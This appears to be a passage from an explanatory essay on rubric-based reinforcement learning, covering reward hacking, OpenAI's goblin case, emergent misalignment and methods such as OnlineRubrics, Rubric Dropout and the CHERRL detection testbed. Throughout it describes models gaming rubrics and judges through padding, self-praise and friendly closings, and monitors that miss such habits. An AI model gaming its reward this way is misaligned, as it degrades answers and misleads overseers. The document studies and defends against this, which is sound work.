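To test their explanation, the researchers left the wording of the criteria unchanged but gave credit only when all the criteria in a related group were met. This recovered about a third of the loss. Having the judge give one overall score for the whole list recovered nearly 40%, which fits the earlier finding by Gunjal and colleagues that a single rating worked best. In the full method, each group also includes a description of a failure that cancels its credit. This method reached 36.8, still far below the original 54.1. Adding up the points therefore explains part of the decline, but most of it remained after these changes.

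The problem also depends on the field. In medicine, two judge models without rubrics preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's, one in about two thirds of pairs and the other in 94%. For creative writing and general conversation, both preferred the trained model's answers. Overlong answers may do more harm in medicine because they can bury urgent advice, such as to call an ambulance.

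### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

The best public account of a mistake spreading through later training is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. A safety researcher had noticed a few goblins and gremlins in its metaphors, so the company counted them and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't look alarming at the time.

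With GPT-5.4, mentions of "goblin" rose further, and the company traced most of them to Nerdy, one of several personalities that users could choose in ChatGPT. Its instructions asked for playful language that undercuts pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the data sets the company checked. The company doesn't say whether this reward came from written criteria, human labels or both, so the case is evidence about flawed rewards in general and applies to flawed rubrics only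 by analogy.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as training went on, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instructions. The company then found many examples with these words in the data for fine-tuning GPT-5.5, which also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It describes a loop in which training rewards a playful style, some rewarded answers contain a verbal habit, the model uses the habit more, and its answers become fine-tuning data that strengthens the habit further.

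OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures less once the personality was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction in Codex to suppress the mentions.

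Mentions of goblins are harmless, which probably helped them last, because nobody had a strong reason to investigate the first few. They were also easy to count once someone looked. A habit of playing down a medicine's risks would be worse and much harder to find by searching for particular words.

### From a narrow flaw to broad misbehaviour

A small share of bad examples can be enough to teach a model bad behaviour. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers fine-tuned six models on solutions to a number puzzle. Only 1.2% of the solutions showed reward hacking, which here meant cheating the test instead of solving the puzzle. Two of the six models, both from the Qwen family, began to cheat within 100 steps of later reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. The others cheated little or not at all, so whether the fault spread depended on the model as well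 as the data.

Other experiments show that a habit learned in a narrow subject can spread well beyond it. In 2025 researchers found that a model fine-tuned on computer code with security holes could start to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked inside the model for the cause in the same insecure-code case, and concludes that the narrow training wears down internal structures that the model's safe behaviour depends on.

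This is the most worrying form of amplification, because a reviewer who found the fault in the code would have no reason to expect problems elsewhere. It resembles the experiment in which conversations about cheese changed a model's views on economics, although in that case the researchers chose the wider lesson in advance.

The insecure code result is weaker evidence about small mistakes, because the data was consistently bad. A few mistakes in a large, sound data set may have quite a different effect. Many of the answers in the original Self-Instruct data were wrong, but in many different ways, and the model still improved. The insecure code repeated one kind of fault throughout, whereas the reversed verdicts in Egashira's experiment were wrong at random and mostly slowed training down.

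A flawed rubric could in principle cause the same kind of spread. A model that learns to reward hack in one setting can go on to misbehave more widely, the problem *Shallow Beliefs* studied. But Mahmoud and colleagues measured only answer quality, so their experiment doesn't show whether a model that pads its medical answers also becomes less honest about other things.

### Labels have shared errors too

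Supporters of written inputs can reply that the comparison with labels is unfair if it treats all labelling mistakes as independent. Labellers often favour the longer answer. They also work from written instructions, and a fault in those can spread through the labels. When Anthropic told its crowdworkers to judge only harmlessness, they often preferred evasive answers, which affected the whole set of labels. Even judgments that seem objective can be unreliable. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a well-known set of human judgments on steps in mathematical reasoning, are wrong.

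Training on labels also multiplies mistakes. The reward model learns whatever pattern the labels share and then applies it to answers that no person has judged. *RubricArmor* cites earlier work in which training too long against such a reward model lowered the quality of the answers, as measured by a better reward model. A preference for long answers in the labels can therefore grow during training, much as a lenient judge's mistakes did in Mahmoud's experiment. The difference is that scattered mistakes in labels can partly cancel before the reward model learns from them.

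Faults are easier to find in written inputs than in labels, provided somebody looks. Because the criteria were in plain language, Mahmoud and colleagues could sort thousands of them and see that hardly any penalised errors. Tens of thousands of choices between two answers can't be sorted this way, because they don't state the criteria behind them. A team can also look for gaps before training starts. *RubricArmor* does this when it repairs rubrics, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did it by editing answers and checking how the reward changed.

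Correcting a mistake also takes less work, because an edit can replace a new round of labels. If the pharmacist restores the line about skipping warfarin, the judge can apply it to every later answer to that question.

A rubric may need correcting more than once. Shan and Shao describe reward hacking of rubrics as overfitting, in which a model adapts to the quirks of one wording instead of the aim behind it. They also note that wording and layout can affect a judge's scores. A corrected rubric is still only one wording, so further training could lead the model to exploit a different gap.

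In the goblin case, removing the faulty reward changed what later training would encourage, but not the answers the model had already written or what GPT-5.5 had already learned from such answers. A developer who corrects a rubric after several months may also have to find every data set that contains answers chosen with the old version, and every model trained on them. At OpenAI, about four months passed between the first count of goblins and the end of the Nerdy personality, and by then the next model was already in training.

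## How much human checking remains

OpenAI could count mentions of goblins because people had already noticed a few. To find a fault that nobody has noticed yet, someone has to read outputs, and the rarer the fault, the more they have to read.

### How many outputs to read

If a fault affects a share p of a model's outputs, the chance that it appears at least once in a random sample of n outputs is:

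1 − (1 − p)^n

To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears in a fraction p of outputs, a person has to read about 3/p randomly chosen outputs. That is about 300 if the fault appears in one output in 100, and about 30,000 if it appears in one in 10,000. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the data set. A sample of 300 works as well for 20 million outputs as for 20,000, although a 1% fault means 200,000 bad outputs in the larger set and only 200 in the smaller.

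Most teams can read 300 outputs. Reading 30,000 in a random search for rare faults would use up most of what a team saves by writing instead of labelling, since OpenAI's labelling in 2022 covered about 33,000 prompts. A targeted search needs far less reading. A dangerous answer that turns up once in 10,000 outputs might turn up once in 100 answers to questions about blood thinners, and a pharmacist who read 300 of those answers would probably find it.

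The formula also assumes that the reader recognises the fault. If she notices it only half the time, she has to read twice as many outputs, and if she never notices it, no sample is large enough. Some faults can't be recognised from a single case, such as a habit of ending answers with "feel free to ask", which looks merely polite when seen once. She needs at least two cases to suspect a habit, which raises the sample for a 1% fault from 300 to about 475, and most readers would probably need more than two.

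One round of reading isn't enough either, because the model keeps changing. The medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained under a weak judge improved for about 200 steps and then got worse, so a reader who checked it only at step 200 would have missed the decline. Several groups have therefore tried to build the checking into training or leave it to other models.

### New criteria during training

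A person who spots a fault can add a criterion against it. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* describes OnlineRubrics, a method in which a model adds such criteria throughout training. In one example, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric only requires the answer to mention limewater turning milky. An answer that adds an accurate but irrelevant remark about solubility still gets full marks.

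Before each update, OnlineRubrics goes through four steps:

1. The current model and a control model each write eight answers to a prompt. The control is either the model as it was before training or the model from the previous step.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in pairs, looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns the useful ones into weighted criteria.
3. A model removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
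4. The judge scores the current model's answers on the old and new criteria together.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,500 general prompts and, separately, on 1,864 science and mathematics prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the trained models' answers to new prompts against criteria written by people. The last column of the table gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, which needs no judge.

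| Criteria used in training | General prompts | Expert prompts | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 58.8 | 37.1 | 36.6 |
| Written by people | 61.0 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| Written by people, plus new ones from OnlineRubrics | 63.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 |

On both sets of prompts, the additions helped about as much as replacing a model's rubrics with people's. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a model compares pairs of answers, the trained model's win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0%, but only from 28.0% to 30.4% after a correction for length. Much of the 8.6-point gain may therefore come from longer answers, which the new criteria should discourage.

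The researchers also give a mathematical reason to add criteria. If the true reward is a weighted sum over a complete list of criteria, then:

error in the training signal ≤ S × total weight of the missing criteria

S depends on the model, not the rubric, so adding a missing criterion lowers the limit, but only if it belongs on the complete list. A mistaken criterion adds its own error. The researchers themselves say the method doesn't recover the whole list.

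o3-mini is instructed to base every new criterion on one of the two answers and not on its own knowledge, so the new criteria, like rubrics worked out from labels, can't require anything that both answers leave out. Using the model from the previous step as the control creates a similar problem, since a habit that grows slowly will appear in both sets of answers. The original model should be a better control for such habits, though the two versions scored about the same.

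### Scoring on part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the rubric as it is and is meant to make it harder to exploit. At each training step, the method drops a random share of the criteria and scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the rest. If a model opens every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy a criterion about organisation, it gains nothing from the summary in steps that drop that criterion. The judge marks every criterion anyway, so the method costs nothing extra.

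The team trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers on separate tests, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. Claude costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so the team didn't use it for training. The table shows the scores Claude gave, at their peak and on average over steps 400 to 600.

| Share of criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
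|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On the science test, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, and 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were missing at each step. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria was worse than dropping none. Stopping at the peak without dropout would have produced a better model than training to step 600 with it. But finding the peak requires a stronger judge or human readers, so dropout is mainly useful to developers who can't check often.

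The medical gains are also uncertain. The largest, 3 points, came from the 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 26.2 with half the criteria dropped and 23.2 with none dropped. Yang and colleagues repeated the dropout run only in this setting, and the second run scored 23.1, no better than without dropout. The larger model's 7-point gain in science is well above this variation, but it comes from a single run.

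Many rubrics contain redundant criteria, which makes dropout less effective. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped in only 12.5% of steps (0.5³). A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole, so the repeated requirement is dropped half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the reported comparisons, but ordinary dropout scored higher in an earlier pair of runs in one of those settings.

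Neither variant can correct a rubric. Dropping a share f of the criteria multiplies the average weight of each one by 1 − f, so a bad criterion keeps its influence relative to the good ones. One model-written rubric in the training data concerns the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. It requires the answer to use each of two medical names for the injury at least twice. A doctor would delete this requirement, but dropout would still reward the repetition in half of the steps.

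Dropout can also remove an essential criterion. If the pharmacist's rubric were longer and the method dropped her criterion against skipping warfarin, training could favour the dangerous answer in that step. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting essential criteria from dropout but haven't tried it, and someone would have to decide which criteria are essential.

### Searching the training record

A model can also search for faults in the record of a training run. To test this, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a testbed from June 2026 in which the researchers plant the fault themselves. One judge model scores each answer normally, while another looks only for a planted feature, such as a friendly closing or praise of the answer itself. The model in training receives:

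score = normal score + 0.5 × feature

The feature counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. Because the researchers recorded both parts, they could see when the model started to collect the bonus instead of improving its answers. They set the start at the step where the bonus had grown and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. It started using friendly closings far sooner than self-praise. Friendly closings were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, while self-praise was less common in good answers. So features that fit naturally into good answers tended to spread sooner, and a human reader is also less likely to question them.

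The detection agent is given the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the two parts of the score. It compares early and late answers, hypothesizes that a particular habit has grown, counts how often that habit occurs at different steps, and narrows down when it began. The better of its two versions found reward hacking in all six runs, for about five cents per run. Its estimate of the start was within 16 steps of the researchers' own in five runs and 82 steps late in the sixth, where the habit grew so gradually that the researchers' estimates ranged from step 301 to step 443.

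A simpler monitor used the same model to read three answers at each of 16 steps, and missed the planted habits in three of the six runs. The habits usually spread quickly once they started, so those 48 answers almost certainly included some examples. The monitor probably missed them because it judged each step separately, and the habits stood out only when someone compared early answers with late ones. A human who reads only the latest answers could miss them too.

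The agent was less reliable at naming the fault. In the run with friendly closings, one version of the agent blamed padding and the other blamed length. A developer who responded by penalising long answers might leave the closings in place. The rate of false alarms is unknown, because all six scored runs contained reward hacking. The two runs in which the model never found the bonus would have been a natural way to test for false alarms. The researchers add that subtler faults may need human auditors.

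### What a human audit can miss

*PRISM* (He, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) combined large-scale generation with a small human audit. It used models to generate about 110,000 rubrics for judging images, along with a pass or fail label for each rule and an overall verdict. An image that fails any critical rule fails overall, and the other rules count by weight. *PRISM* kept a separate test set of 1,000 rubrics. After training on 10,000 of the examples, a 4-billion-parameter model got every rule and the verdict right on 30.1% of the test set, up from 9.5%.

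Models had labelled the test set too, so the researchers had people check 100 of its rubrics, which contained 967 rule labels. Two annotators labelled every rule without seeing the original labels, and a third person settled their disagreements. The final human labels matched the original ones on 98.55% of the rules and 92% of the verdicts, which means 14 rule labels and eight verdicts were wrong. Agreement was lower on verdicts because each depends on about ten rules, and one wrong label can change it.

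The 98.55% may overstate the accuracy of the model's labels. The annotators disagreed with each other on about 84 rules, yet only 14 of the original labels were found to be wrong, so the third person must have sided with the model on at least 70 of the 84. That agreement is weaker evidence if the third person could see the model's labels. When ByteDance's Seed2.0 Lite, which wrote the labels, was later tested, it matched every label and the verdict in only 38.3% of cases, although it didn't have the formula for the verdict this time. Its labels apparently vary between attempts.

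A sample of 100 rubrics gives a 95% chance of catching a fault only if about 3% or more of all the rubrics have it. The sample also came from the test set, which included only rubrics that Seed2.0 Lite had given full marks for specificity, reasonableness, completeness and coherence. The training data had a lower threshold, so the audit provides little evidence about the quality of the 110,000 rubrics that models can learn from.

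The annotators checked whether each label was right, not whether the rubric had the right rules. If a rubric for the warfarin question omitted the signs of bleeding, every label could still be correct and the annotators would find nothing wrong. Seed2.0 Lite was the only check on whether the rules were complete. That check had little effect on the results, since the trained model still reached 29.4% when He and colleagues left out the filtering.

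### When models check models

Sceptics object that such methods are circular, because a model that checks an answer will approve the same mistake as the model that scored it if both have the same blind spot. This may have happened in the CHERRL experiments. The model that learned to praise its own answers scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, against 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, where another model compares answers, the self-praising model scored higher, with 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that the comparing model shared some of the preferences that training had exploited.

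Supporters reply that developers can use judge models from different companies, as Yang and colleagues did with GPT-4o-mini and Claude. The two judges' scores rose together at first and then diverged, which a fixed bias in either judge couldn't have caused. A second judge is therefore useful when it disagrees with the first, but when both approve an answer, the answer may be good or both may have missed the same flaw. Cisco's revision loop has the same limit because it relies on disagreement between models.

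Adding more judges helps less than it seems. If the mistakes of every pair of judges have a correlation of ρ, then n judges are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent judges

The nine judges in Gupta and Joshi's survey were worth about two independent votes, so ρ would be about 0.44. Even a hundred judges with the same ρ would be worth less than 2.3 votes. Replacing a judge with one that makes different mistakes would help more than adding another similar one. Judges from different families may well differ in this way, but Yang and colleagues didn't measure whether they do. A developer can measure this only on answers for which people or a program have already established the correct verdict.

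People share blind spots too, as Cisco's annotators did when they overlooked piracy. But people and models probably miss different things, so a second opinion from a human reader is more useful than one from another model.

### The checks that still need people

Choosing a judge still requires human marks to compare it with. Before training with OnlineRubrics, the team collected human marks on two to six answers for each of 1,000 prompts, at least 2,000 answers in all, and compared candidate judges with them. The judges averaged 0.768 on expert prompts and 0.811 on general ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human marks are therefore most necessary in expert fields, where they cost most. A team can reuse the marks in later training runs as long as the judge and the subject stay the same.

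Someone who knows the subject, such as the pharmacist, should also read the rubrics, because neither OnlineRubrics nor dropout can correct a wrong line or add what every answer omits. If there are too many to read, she can start with the subjects where a mistake could hurt someone.

A person also has to decide whether a change is a fault. A detection agent can show that "feel free to ask" has become much more common, but a company might welcome this in a customer service assistant and object to it in a medical one. Even in CHERRL, where the researchers knew which habits they had planted, five of them rated 120 answers to check that people could reliably see those habits.

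Checking 300 random outputs at each of four points in training would take 1,200 human readings, less than 4% of the number of prompts in OpenAI's 2022 comparison data. Each round would probably catch any fault that affects at least 1% of outputs and that a reader can recognise in a single case. Comparing the four samples could also reveal habits that look harmless in a single output. To find rarer dangers, someone has to anticipate them and take targeted samples, such as another 300 answers about blood thinners.
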